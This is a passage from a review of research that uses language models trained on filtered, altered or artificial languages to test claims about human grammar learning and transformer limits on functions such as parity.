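*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) reports a more negative result from an experiment that inserted invented nouns into the training text instead of removing anything. In the direct condition, the model saw sentences like "[new word] loves herself", which reveal that the new noun is feminine. In the indirect condition, another noun came between the new noun and "herself", as in "[new word] helping the child loves herself". According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the models learned from the direct examples but failed to generalise from the indirect ones. This need not conflict with the positive results. A model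 can learn an invented noun's gender only from the few sentences that contain that noun, whereas patterns related to the rule behind "a beautiful five days" appear throughout the corpus.

The difficulty of the test sentences may matter too. *Investigating Generalization of Unlike Coordination in Language Models via Filtered-Corpus Training* studied phrases that join different kinds of expression, such as "a doctor and proud of it". Models that had seen only matching kinds joined could learn to accept such phrases, but they may still have needed direct examples for the harder cases.

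A model can succeed after filtering without having generalised. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each fact the model had learned, along with many that mentioned only one of them. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts right, and the filtered model still got all but 261 of those right.

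No rule of grammar connects Warsaw with Poland, so the remaining correct answers must come from mentions the filter missed, lucky guesses or other cues. Filtering also helped with some questions by removing plausible wrong answers. With *Warsaw* gone from the text, for instance, a model is more likely to choose *Prague* as the capital of the Czech Republic.

### When a model's success applies to children

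Warstadt and Bowman set out the further assumptions needed to apply a filtered model's success to children. They define a *learning scenario* as a learner, with its inductive biases, and its environment. An *advantage* is anything in the scenario, inborn or environmental, that makes the learner more likely to acquire some *target* knowledge. An ablation experiment removes one advantage and checks whether the learner still acquires the target.

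Suppose we want to know whether children must hear clauses nested three deep, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", before they can tell that *live* would be wrong at the end. Researchers remove all such sentences from a corpus and train a model on the rest. Suppose also that neither children nor the model starts with a preference for hierarchical grammar. If the model succeeds, children should be able to succeed without those sentences too. They have everything the model had, and they can also see the things people talk about, which Warstadt and Bowman assume can only help.

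If the model fails, it may have needed the nested sentences, or it may have needed the experience of the world that children have and it lacks. To conclude that children need the sentences, researchers would have to give the model every advantage a child has. Taking advantages away from a model is much easier than giving it eyes, a body and people to talk to, so successes are usually more informative about children than failures.

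A model's success carries over to children only if the model has no other advantage over them, and real models have several. They learn from edited text with punctuation, and they can hold more words in working memory. Misra and Mahowald's models also went through the same 100 million words up to 20 times, a degree of repetition no child gets.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that an inborn bias is unnecessary, not that people lack it. Something can be both learnable and innate because, as Warstadt and Bowman point out, a child born with useful knowledge has a head start over one who has to learn it.

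### The poverty of the stimulus

Many linguists have argued that children need inborn knowledge of grammar. According to their *poverty of the stimulus* argument, the language children hear fits several rules, yet children reliably settle on the right one. They conclude that children must have a bias towards the right kind of rule, because general learning ability can't explain this. The classic example is forming a question, where a child could learn to move either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. Sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children by one estimate, yet children correctly move the main verb's auxiliary by about the age of five.

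*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* tested this argument on four patterns: question formation, islands, *binding* (who words like *herself* can refer to), and *wanna*, which can replace *want to* in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" The test had nine subcategories with 500 minimal pairs each. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% in every subcategory, so the test sentences seem sound.

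The researchers built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range that children hear by age five. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They made one version without direct evidence and another with direct evidence at its natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for binding. These are average scores over three seeds, with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, for comparison:

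| Pattern | Transformer, 10 million words, filtered | Transformer, 50 million, filtered | Transformer, 50 million, unfiltered | 5-gram, 50 million, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% | 61.4% |
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 62.1% | 43.1% |
| *Wanna* | 77.7% | 84.9% | 75.2% | 74.6% |

With filtered training data, all the transformer's scores were statistically above chance, and the researchers conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical patterns from indirect evidence alone. The comparison with the 5-gram model suggests a narrower conclusion. On question formation, the 5-gram model did slightly better than the transformer, even though it can't represent the rule. On *wanna*, the 5-gram model's score fell from 74.6% with the filtered corpus to 5.8% with the unfiltered one, so results on that test can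 depend on the frequency of a few phrases. Binding and islands provide better evidence, since the transformer scored well above the 5-gram model on both.

LSTMs also had trouble with question formation. The paper describes them as consistently above chance when trained on 50 million words or more, but in its detailed results they scored 45.8% on this pattern at 50 million words.

Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference, which is a problem for the idea that children's success depends on a few rare, decisive sentences. But the researchers defined direct evidence narrowly, as sentences that both support the right rule and rule out the wrong one. They acknowledge that the remaining text may contain other important cues.

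Children still learn most of these patterns from less language than the models do. To see whether a suitable bias would close the gap, the researchers tried training transformers on nested brackets first, steering their attention with grammatical trees, and making them favour nearby words early in training. These changes generally improved the models' grammar but did not consistently help with the four patterns. Children may have a different bias, or they may benefit from something that text lacks.

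### The dispute over missing objects

A separate dispute concerns sentences like "I know who you talked with yesterday". Here *who* is a *filler*, and the place after *with*, where a name could have stood, is a *gap*. A filler needs a gap, so "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" is ungrammatical. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy tested several language models on such sentences in 2023. The models predicted a gap after a filler, but less strongly inside an island. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that a learner without inborn grammar could acquire these rules from text, so the poverty of the stimulus argument fails here.

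Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied that the models had mastered only the simple cases. They tested two constructions in which a second gap rescues a sentence that would otherwise be wrong:

- **Parasitic gaps:** "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is not.
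- **Across-the-board movement:** "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but the version with "annoy you soon" is not.

They measured each model's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives a word, at the point where the two versions diverge. A model passed if

*surprisal(you) − surprisal(soon) > 0*

meaning that it found the correct continuation more likely, by however little. They tested seven models on 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement. GPT-3 did best, with 40.9% and 71.6%. No other model scored above 18.1% on the first construction or 30.1% on the second.

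A model might have learned the rule but still have a strong general preference for *annoy you* over *annoy soon*. Lan and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model at least accepted a gap more readily with a filler than without one. They report that this test showed no adequate grasp of the two constructions either.

The model that Lan and colleagues retrained with added examples improved considerably. They take this as tentative evidence that the original text was insufficient, which supports the argument for innate knowledge. Three of the seven models had seen far more text than any child, and GPT-J's training data would take a child over 36,000 years to hear. Lan and colleagues accept that children have other sources of information, such as tone of voice and social cues, but they see no reason why the harder cases should depend on them, since the models learned simple gaps from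 text alone.

The retraining experiment shows that direct examples were enough for that model. It doesn't rule out that another general learner could have succeeded with the original text, since a learner that makes poor use of indirect evidence would also improve when given direct examples. Lan and colleagues' results suggest that the learner matters. GPT-3, which is much larger than GPT-J and had received additional supervised training, did far better on both constructions, even though GPT-J had by their count trained on more than three times as much text. A shortage of text therefore can't be the whole explanation for GPT-J's failure. The test sentences may also have contributed, given that GPT-2 did better on Pistotti and colleagues' simpler ones.

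Lan and colleagues argue that engineers have spent decades adapting these models to language, so any hidden bias probably favours the right patterns and makes a failure more telling. This also weakens Wilcox and colleagues' argument, because a model that engineers selected for its success with language may not be a neutral learner. Neither group can settle the question with models whose biases nobody has measured.

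## Do language models learn natural languages more easily than unnatural ones?

Researchers can measure a learner's biases by training it on languages that no human community speaks and testing how well it learns them. Many of these experiments respond to a claim that Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made about ChatGPT and similar systems in the *New York Times* in 2023: "these programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In this debate, an *impossible* language is one that people could not acquire as they acquire English, for example because its grammar depends on counting words. Chomsky thinks children are born with expectations that rule such languages out. If language models have no comparable limits, the argument goes, we can learn nothing about human language from their success with English.

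Chomsky and his co-authors cited one experiment, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020), which found that recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs) could learn subject–verb agreement from partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) thought this was too little evidence for such a sweeping claim, and tested the claim in *Mission*. Linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, so the researchers picked examples they expected nobody to dispute.

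A finished English model can't test the claim. GPT-2 gives reversed English a very low probability, but so would any model that had learned English, however easily it could have learned reversed English instead. Researchers therefore have to train a new model on the altered language. If *g* is a rule that alters every sentence of a corpus *D*, they compare

*M(T(A, D, s))* with *M(T(A, g(D), s))*

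where *M* measures how well each model predicts new sentences in its own language. The usual measure is *perplexity*. For a text of *N* tokens,

*perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )*

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

### Shuffling, reversing and counting

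Kallini and colleagues altered a 100-million-word English corpus in twelve ways. They trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on each altered version and on three control versions, with five seeds for each, for a total of 75 models. The table shows what some of the alterations do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits *bookshelf* into three tokens.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
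| One fixed shuffle for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| One fixed shuffle within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Full reversal | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb ending moved four words to the right | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

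In the last row, *S* marks a singular verb. The control for that language puts the *S* directly after *clean*. (The reversed languages and their control also contain a marker at a random point, which the table leaves out.)

After about 500 of the 3,000 training steps, the perplexities had clearly separated. Shuffling each sentence at random gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles for each sentence length and then the shuffles within small groups. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages came much closer to their control, and the counting languages barely differed from theirs.

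For the counting languages, the researchers therefore measured how well each model predicted the marker itself. GPT-2 did best when the marker directly followed the verb, worse when it came four tokens later and worst at four words later, though it still learned both counting rules. Swapping activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects showed that all three kinds of model carry the subject's number forward in the same way, but the control model reached nearly 100% on this test earlier in training.

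They also trained probing classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish noun phrases, verb phrases and other phrase types. For the reversed and counting languages, the probes' accuracy hardly differed from that of the controls. Someone using only these probes would not have discovered that some of the languages took longer to learn.

### What makes an altered language hard?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) were not persuaded. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, they point out that a random shuffle leaves no word order to learn, and that a separate shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many arbitrary languages at once, so any learner should find these hard. They add that every learning algorithm must do badly on some kinds of data, so it is no surprise that GPT-2 does too. They give more weight to the finding that the same models learned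 several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

The objection is decisive for the random shuffle. Even an ideal learner would have a higher perplexity on it, because nobody can predict a random order. A sentence of nine different tokens has 362,880 possible orders, which can raise an ideal learner's perplexity by a factor of up to about four. The fixed alterations, however, are reversible, so an ideal learner could give each altered sentence the same probability as the original, and its perplexity would not change. Any extra perplexity on these languages therefore reflects something that GPT-2 failed to learn.

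That failure need not reflect a human-like bias, though. GPT-2 reads from left to right, and the first words of a sentence don't show how long it will be, or therefore which of the fixed shuffles applies. Kallini and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards *information locality*, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. Small shuffles disturb this less than large ones, and full reversal leaves every distance unchanged, which fits the order of most of the results, but not all. Putting every other token first moves neighbouring words half a sentence apart, yet that language's perplexity was among the closest to English's.

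The counting languages come closest to what Chomsky had in mind, but their control is a poor example of a natural rule because "directly after the verb" is also a position in a string of words. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiments never compare an impossible language with one whose rules depend on phrases.

Chomsky's claim that language models learn natural and unnatural languages equally easily is false for GPT-2 if the fixed shuffles count as languages, but nearly true for reversal and counting. Bowers and Mitchell conclude that language models lack children's innate biases and that these results rule them out as models of human language learning. That conclusion requires a comparison with children, but nobody has raised children on reversed English to measure how much harder it is to learn.

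### Results from other languages

English might be a special case. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the experiment in twelve languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used Wikipedia text in nine languages. All three teams trained GPT-2 Small, but they differed in several other ways:

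| | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural languages | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Training text per language | 100 million words | about 10 million words | 90 million tokens |
| Tokens | pieces of words | mostly pieces of words | whole words |
| Warm-up (gradual rise of the learning rate) | yes | yes | no |
| Seeds | 5 | 3 | apparently 1 |

The last entry is an inference. Six alterations and three controls in each of nine languages make 81 datasets, and the paper reports about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per run, which suggests about one run per dataset.

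Both later studies address two questions. The first is whether a model learns each natural language more easily than altered versions of *that* language. Yang and colleagues found that it almost always does. They tried nine alterations in every language, and the natural version had the lowest average perplexity at every checkpoint. The only exception was Italian with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped, which scored slightly better than ordinary Italian, though not significantly.

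Ziv and colleagues found no overall advantage for natural languages. They averaged the difference between the natural and altered curves over the whole of training. The natural language's curve was lower on average in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what coin tosses would give (p = 0.892), and many of the curves almost coincided. The results varied with the alteration. The natural version had the lower average in eight of nine languages when the researchers swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when they reversed the sentence or exchanged its first and third words.

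The two results on reversal are compatible with a small difference in difficulty that can favor either the natural or the reversed language. The results conflict more sharply on the fixed shuffle for each sentence length. In the other two studies, this shuffle was much harder to learn than the natural language, but here at least one of the nine languages was no easier to learn than its shuffled version.

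The whole-word vocabulary may be part of the reason. It holds about 50,000 words, so rarer words presumably share a single "unknown" symbol, and the model has to learn each inflected form separately. A model that has learned little beyond the frequency of each word will do equally well on any word order, because shuffling doesn't change frequencies. If these models were in that state, their nearly identical curves would be weak evidence about their biases. The missing warm-up seems a less likely cause. Kallini and colleagues tried three warm-up lengths and the ranking of languages stayed the same, although they never trained without warm-up.

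Ziv and colleagues acknowledge these differences but reply that a measure of human-like bias shouldn't depend on training settings. That seems right if the aim is to explain why some kinds of language exist and others don't. Their reply is also a reason to repeat the experiment with several seeds and both kinds of token, which would show whether the recipe *T* explains the disagreement.

### Comparing one language with another

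The two teams largely agree that natural languages as a group are not easier to learn than altered ones. Yang and colleagues found that Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier that tried to separate natural from altered languages by perplexity reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

Ziv and colleagues applied a different standard, comparing how much perplexity varies between languages under the same alteration with how much it varies between versions of one language. If impossibility had the largest effect on perplexity, the versions of one language should differ more, but they differed far less. Every version of Russian and Italian had higher perplexity than every version of the other seven languages.

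This test is difficult to interpret because perplexity depends on how a text is divided into tokens. Suppose two models give a text the same total probability, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 2,000. If the first has a perplexity of 100, the second has a perplexity of 10, although they predict the text equally well. A shared "unknown" symbol also distorts the comparison, because a symbol that stands for many words is easier to predict than any one of them. That might help explain why Italian came out harder than Finnish, which has many more word forms. These problems matter little when researchers compare versions of one language that contain the same tokens, so the first question has a more reliable answer.

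Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, note that other factors also influence which languages exist, such as efficient communication, social pressures and historical accident, so a language might be common even though it is somewhat hard to learn. A clean division between natural and unnatural languages would be strong evidence that general learning biases shape languages, but its absence doesn't show that those biases play no part. A fairer test, and the minimum they ask for, is that each natural language be easier to learn than its own altered versions. In their tests on English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew, with a different transformer, the natural language was not always easier.

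The stage of training also matters. Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of natural languages was clearest early in training and that by the end it was no longer significant for some comparisons in French, Italian and Portuguese. With three seeds, the lack of significance is only weak evidence that the difference had disappeared. But average performance over training and the final score can support different conclusions, and Chomsky's phrase "equal facility" could refer to either.

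### When perplexity and grammar tests disagree

A language can also have low perplexity because it is more regular. Yang and colleagues rearranged only the noun phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese, putting determiners, numbers, adjectives and nouns into one of five fixed orders, two of which linguists have not found in any language. One of these produces "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." All five orders, including the one English normally uses, gave lower perplexity than the natural text. Real English allows exceptions such as "a beautiful five days", and a fixed order removes them, which makes the text more predictable.

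The researchers therefore also used minimal pairs. They measured how often a model trained on natural text preferred the natural order, and subtracted how often a model trained on a rearranged version preferred its own. The difference was positive for both unattested orders in all four languages, so the models learned those orders less reliably. But in English and Chinese it was positive for all five orders, so only the Italian and Portuguese results begin to separate attested orders from unattested ones.

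Even a carefully altered corpus contains mistakes, because software has to find the phrases before a rule can move them, and it sometimes gets them wrong. Xu and colleagues, who trained models on unusual but conceivable word orders, warned that these mistakes might explain part or even all of their results.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, avoided teaching any order at all. People prefer to put adjectives closest to the noun, then numbers, then words like *these*, as in "these two fluffy dogs". In experiments with invented languages, people choose such orders even when they have only ever seen one modifier at a time. The researchers recreated this situation by filtering a 100-million-token Wikipedia corpus. They split every phrase like "these two dogs" into versions with a single modifier, such as "these dogs" and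 "two dogs". Then they trained transformers of three sizes, with five seeds each, and compared the probabilities of the two orders:

*log p(these two dogs | context) − log p(two these dogs | context)*

The models preferred the human-like order in 70–76% of 150 test pairs, and larger models did no better. The preference was strongest when words like *these* were combined with numbers, at 80–94%, and weakest when they were combined with adjectives. People show the opposite pattern, with their strongest preference in the combinations with adjectives.

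One proposed source of the human preference is that adjectives are more closely associated with particular nouns than numbers or demonstratives (words like *these*) are. The corpus had that property, but the property didn't predict the models' choices. Phrases such as "the two dogs" may have contributed to the models' preference, since the filter covered only demonstratives, numbers and adjectives. A model could treat *these* like *the* and put it first. But "the fluffy dogs" should help in the same way with adjectives, where the preference was weakest, so this can't be the whole explanation.

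### Preferences about how sentences fit together

Shuffling and reordering can't easily give English a new system of case endings. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) converted English sentences into representations of their meaning and used computer grammars to express those meanings in 96 invented languages. They trained GPT-2 Small on each language with three seeds and tested 34 grammatical points with minimal pairs. The models averaged 88.4% accuracy.

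The languages differed, among other things, in which participant carried a case ending. In *accusative* languages it is the object of a verb like *eat*, and in *ergative* languages it is the one who does the eating. The table compares the models' accuracy with the number of real languages of each type in a sample:

| Word order | Accusative: accuracy | Accusative: languages | Ergative: accuracy | Ergative: languages |
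|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object | 94.1% | 9 | 89.3% | 1 |
| Subject–object–verb | 87.0% | 29 | 84.6% | 16 |
| Verb–object–subject | 86.2% | 1 | 89.0% | 2 |

In each row, the type that the models learned better is also the more common one, although the last row is based on three languages. The researchers' suggested explanation is that the models may favour languages in which related sentences begin the same way. With subject–verb–object order and accusative endings, "Mary sleeps" and "Mary eats apple-*ca*" both begin with *Mary*. With ergative endings, *Mary* would take an ending only in the second sentence, so the two would begin differently.

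The match did not hold for more complex constructions. The study focused on *action nominals*, which express an event as a noun, as in "John's destruction of the city". Some languages mark the participants as in a full sentence, while others, like English, mark them like the dependents of an ordinary noun. Languages also differ in whether a verb in a subordinate clause keeps its full form or takes a reduced one.

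The models learned the sentence-like type more easily with reduced verbs (84.0%) than with full ones (73.7%), and this type is also more common with reduced verbs (14 languages compared with 3). But the models did best on noun-like marking with reduced verbs (89.7%), a combination that does not occur in the sample. All the invented languages took their content from English, which may have made the English-like type easier. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld also think that real languages face pressures that these experiments leave out. For example, speakers may use action nominals for different purposes depending on what other constructions their language offers.

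### Do other architectures have more human-like preferences?

All the models since Mitchell and Bowers's recurrent networks were transformers, so their preferences might come from the architecture. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) kept the data fixed and compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, each with and without a *stack*, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first and so suits phrases nested inside other phrases.

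They generated 32 small languages that differed only in word-order choices, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. They trained each model on sentences of three to eight tokens, with five seeds, and tested it on longer sentences. They correlated perplexity with how common each combination of word orders is among the world's languages. A negative correlation means the model does better on common orders. The stack in these results is the simpler of the two kinds they tried, and it blends alternative ways of storing items into one memory.

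| Model | New short sentences | 9–10 tokens | Longer sentences | Nested relative clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | −0.66 | −0.57 | −0.25 |
| Simple recurrent network with stack | −0.24 | −0.58 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| LSTM with stack | 0.54 | −0.60 | −0.66 | −0.55 |
| Transformer | 0.02 | −0.58 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Transformer with stack | 0.01 | −0.44 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

None of these models showed a reliable preference for common word orders on sentences like those in training, but all of them did on slightly longer sentences. On the longest and most complex sentences, the preference remained mainly in the recurrent networks and disappeared or reversed in the transformers. Testing only GPT-2, or only sentences as short as the training examples, could therefore give the wrong impression of word-order preferences in neural networks generally.

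El-Naggar and colleagues argue that a limited memory may push a learner towards the patterns that human languages favour. The simple recurrent network with the simpler stack also had the lowest average perplexity (286, compared with 383 without the stack and 316 for the plain transformer). But the same stack made the LSTM worse, raising its average from 344 to 482. The second kind of stack, which keeps alternative histories apart and can in theory handle more complex languages, produced less consistent preferences. Its results also varied more from seed to seed, so its weaker match with human languages may come from unstable training rather than a different bias.

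## What do artificial languages with known rules show about an architecture?

Researchers can avoid the software errors that affect altered English by using *formal languages*, sets of strings that a mathematical rule defines exactly. The rule determines the correct answer for every string, so nobody has to judge whether a test item is acceptable. Researchers can also use a program to generate as many strings as they need, and can control the strings' length and how often each pattern occurs.

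A *finite automaton* is one way to write down such a rule. It is an imaginary machine with a fixed number of states, which reads a string one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table. The *parity* language contains every string of *a*s and *b*s with an odd number of *b*s, and its automaton needs only two states:

| Current state | If the next symbol is *a* | If the next symbol is *b* |
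|---|---|---|
| EVEN (start) | stay in EVEN | go to ODD |
| ODD | stay in ODD | go to EVEN |

A string belongs to the language if the machine ends in ODD. The string *abbab* takes the machine through EVEN, ODD, EVEN, EVEN and ODD, so *abbab* belongs. Swapping any *a* for a *b*, or the reverse, changes whether a string belongs.

### Three claims about parity

The claim that an architecture "can do" parity has three possible meanings. The table gives the current evidence on each for models that answer without writing out intermediate steps.

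| Claim | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| *Representable*: some setting of the weights gives the right answer at every length | yes, with at least two layers | yes |
| *Trainable*: training finds weights that work at the training length | sometimes, on short strings | yes |
| *Generalising*: the trained model also works on longer strings | no, in the tests so far | yes |

The first claim does not involve the training data *D*, the recipe *T* or the seed *s*. The other two are about *p(A, D)*, the share of training runs that succeed. They differ only in whether the measurement *M* uses strings of the training length or longer strings.

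An LSTM reads one symbol at a time, so it can imitate the automaton by storing whether the count so far is odd. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which recurrent networks learned parity easily and generalized to longer strings.

A transformer handles all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so it can't update a count symbol by symbol. Hahn proved in 2020 that under two simplified models of attention, no transformer computes parity at every length. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak used a more realistic model of attention and built by hand a transformer that does. Their design gave each position a code that depended on the length of the whole string, which ordinary transformers don't do. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), Kozachinskiy,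 Steifer and Wałęga removed this and other unrealistic assumptions with a four-layer design. They also proved that a transformer with only one layer can't compute parity at every length.

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers from scratch with the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes as their hand-built solution, but training did not find that solution. A small change to one particular weight ruined the hand-built network.

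### Why parity is hard to train

Hahn and Rofin showed that this fragility is unavoidable. Their explanation uses *average sensitivity*, which is the number of positions in a string where changing the symbol changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length *n*. For parity it is *n*, because changing any symbol changes the answer. For *majority* (whether there are more *b*s than *a*s) it grows only like √*n*, and for a rule that depends on the first symbol alone it is 1. For strings of length three, the values are 3, 1.5 and 1.

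Because attention weights add up to 1, one symbol's influence tends to shrink like 1/*n*, where *n* is the input length. But changing one bit always flips the parity, so a transformer that computes parity has to magnify this tiny influence into opposite answers. It can do this with very large weights or with *layer normalisation*, a standard step that rescales activations to a common size and therefore magnifies differences between nearly equal activations. Both methods also magnify small errors in the weights, which makes the network fragile.

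The theorem concerns *sharpness*, the average squared change in a network's output when all its weights move by a random step of length *ρ*. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1 and the network gives them correctly, then

*lim (ρ → 0) lim inf (n → ∞) sharpness ≥ lim inf (n → ∞) [average sensitivity / n] − ε*

where *ε* shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, the fraction is always 1, which is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. However small the step, it therefore ruins the network on long enough strings. For majority, the fraction goes to 0 and the theorem predicts no such problem.

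This explains the failures in both training and generalisation. The correct weights lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. Weights that are close to correct may work at the training length but will fail on long enough strings.

Hahn and Rofin checked the prediction by training transformers on strings of fixed lengths between 4 and 30, with ten runs per length. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority and two other low-sensitivity functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. At length 25, in 39 successful runs, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. They left out runs that did not converge, so these experiments don't show how often training succeeds. The theorem applies to very long strings, and it describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. It covers transformers in which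 each position can attend to the whole string, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether left-to-right models have the same limits.

Parity becomes much easier if the model can write down the running answer after each symbol. Each answer then depends only on the previous answer and the next symbol, so sensitivity stays constant however long the string is. In Hahn and Rofin's experiment, sharpness remained low even at lengths of around 300. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) cites a proof by Kim and Suzuki that transformers learn parity efficiently when the training data include such steps. The paper also analyses a form of training that gradually removes the steps until the model has to answer directly.

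### Later results on training and generalisation

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They consider strings whose answer stays the same whichever single symbol is changed. Parity has no such strings. They proved that, for long enough strings, the weights that compute any function with too few of them have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so random initial weights almost surely don't compute the function. They call these functions "provably unlearnable". That seems too strong, because training moves the weights away from their initial values. The theorem also covers the first-symbol rule, which transformers learn well at the lengths researchers have tried.

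Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measured how quickly the share of correct weight settings shrinks as strings get longer. They studied one-layer transformers whose attention becomes more selective on longer strings. They trained each model on strings of up to 51 symbols with 20 seeds, and then tested it on strings ten times as long:

| Task | Share of weight settings that solve it at length *n* | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
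|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | constant | 100% |
| Majority | proportional to 1/(*n* log *n*) | 82.6% |
| Report the symbol at a given position | proportional to 1/*n*³ | 59.6% |

The last task shows that a rule can be representable and trainable without generalising, since guessing would score 50% and the models did well at the training lengths. Zhu and Chiang traced the failure to two small errors in the attention scores that grow with position. They raised accuracy to 85.1% by changing the design to control the faster-growing error. Volume doesn't perfectly match generalisation, because another position code reduced the volume for majority but raised accuracy on it to 87.5%. The volume for parity is zero, but this isn't evidence about training, because one-layer transformers can't represent parity across all lengths.

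Recent experiments give conflicting results on how hard parity is on short strings. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained a four-layer transformer on 65,536 examples of eight-symbol strings. Its accuracy on those examples was only 49.7–59.1% across five seeds. Only 256 such strings exist, so a network of that size could have memorised every answer. The obstacle must therefore lie in training, as Altabaa and colleagues conclude.

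But *Sometimes less is more* (2026) succeeded on longer strings with a different training method. A GPT model limited to 10,000 training steps reliably learned the parity of 16 symbols from a fixed set of 8,000 examples. When every example was new, it failed beyond 10 symbols. So transformers can learn parity on short strings, and more varied data can slow learning down.

### How many examples does a pattern need?

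Formal languages also let researchers study how performance depends on how many times a pattern occurs in the training data. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can get the wrong answer, even with exact counts, when they generate many datasets, train a model on each and plot its error against the number of occurrences.

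They used probabilistic automata, which attach a probability to each transition and so can generate random strings. One of their automata has two branches. If the first symbol is *a*, it produces only *a*s, which should be easy for a transformer to learn. If the first symbol is *b*, it produces a string with an odd number of *b*s. Lowering the probability of the second branch makes these parity strings rarer, but it also changes the typical length of the strings. If a model does badly on parity, the cause could be too few examples, the change in length or the difficulty of parity itself.

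The researchers describe the experiment as a causal graph:

*automaton → dataset → trained model → performance*

The automaton also affects performance directly, because a model's score depends on how its predictions compare with the automaton's probabilities. The automaton therefore affects both how often the pattern occurs and how hard it is to learn. Statisticians call such a common cause a *confounder*.

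Let *G* be the automaton and *M* the model's error. Someone who *selects* the datasets that happen to contain *N* occurrences measures

*E[M | N] = Σ P(G | N) · E[M | G, N]*

while someone who *forces* every automaton to produce datasets with *N* occurrences measures

*E[M | do(N)] = Σ P(G) · E[M | G, N]*

Both sums run over the automata and differ only in their weights; *do* marks an intervention. Selection gives more weight to automata that often produce *N* occurrences, whereas forcing keeps the original weights.

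Suppose an easy and a hard automaton are equally likely, and models trained on datasets with *N* occurrences have errors of 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The easy automaton produces such a dataset with probability 0.1 and the hard one with probability 0.4. Among the selected datasets, the hard automaton's share is

*0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8*

so the expected error is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42. If the experimenter forces *N* occurrences, each automaton keeps its share of one half, and the expected error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

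Selection can even reverse a trend. Suppose that with fewer occurrences both errors are higher by 0.1, but this time the easy automaton is the one that usually produces such datasets:

| | Fewer occurrences | *N* occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Error, easy automaton | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Error, hard automaton | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the easy automaton produces this count | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the hard automaton produces this count | 0.1 | 0.4 |
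| Expected error when selecting | 0.28 | 0.42 |
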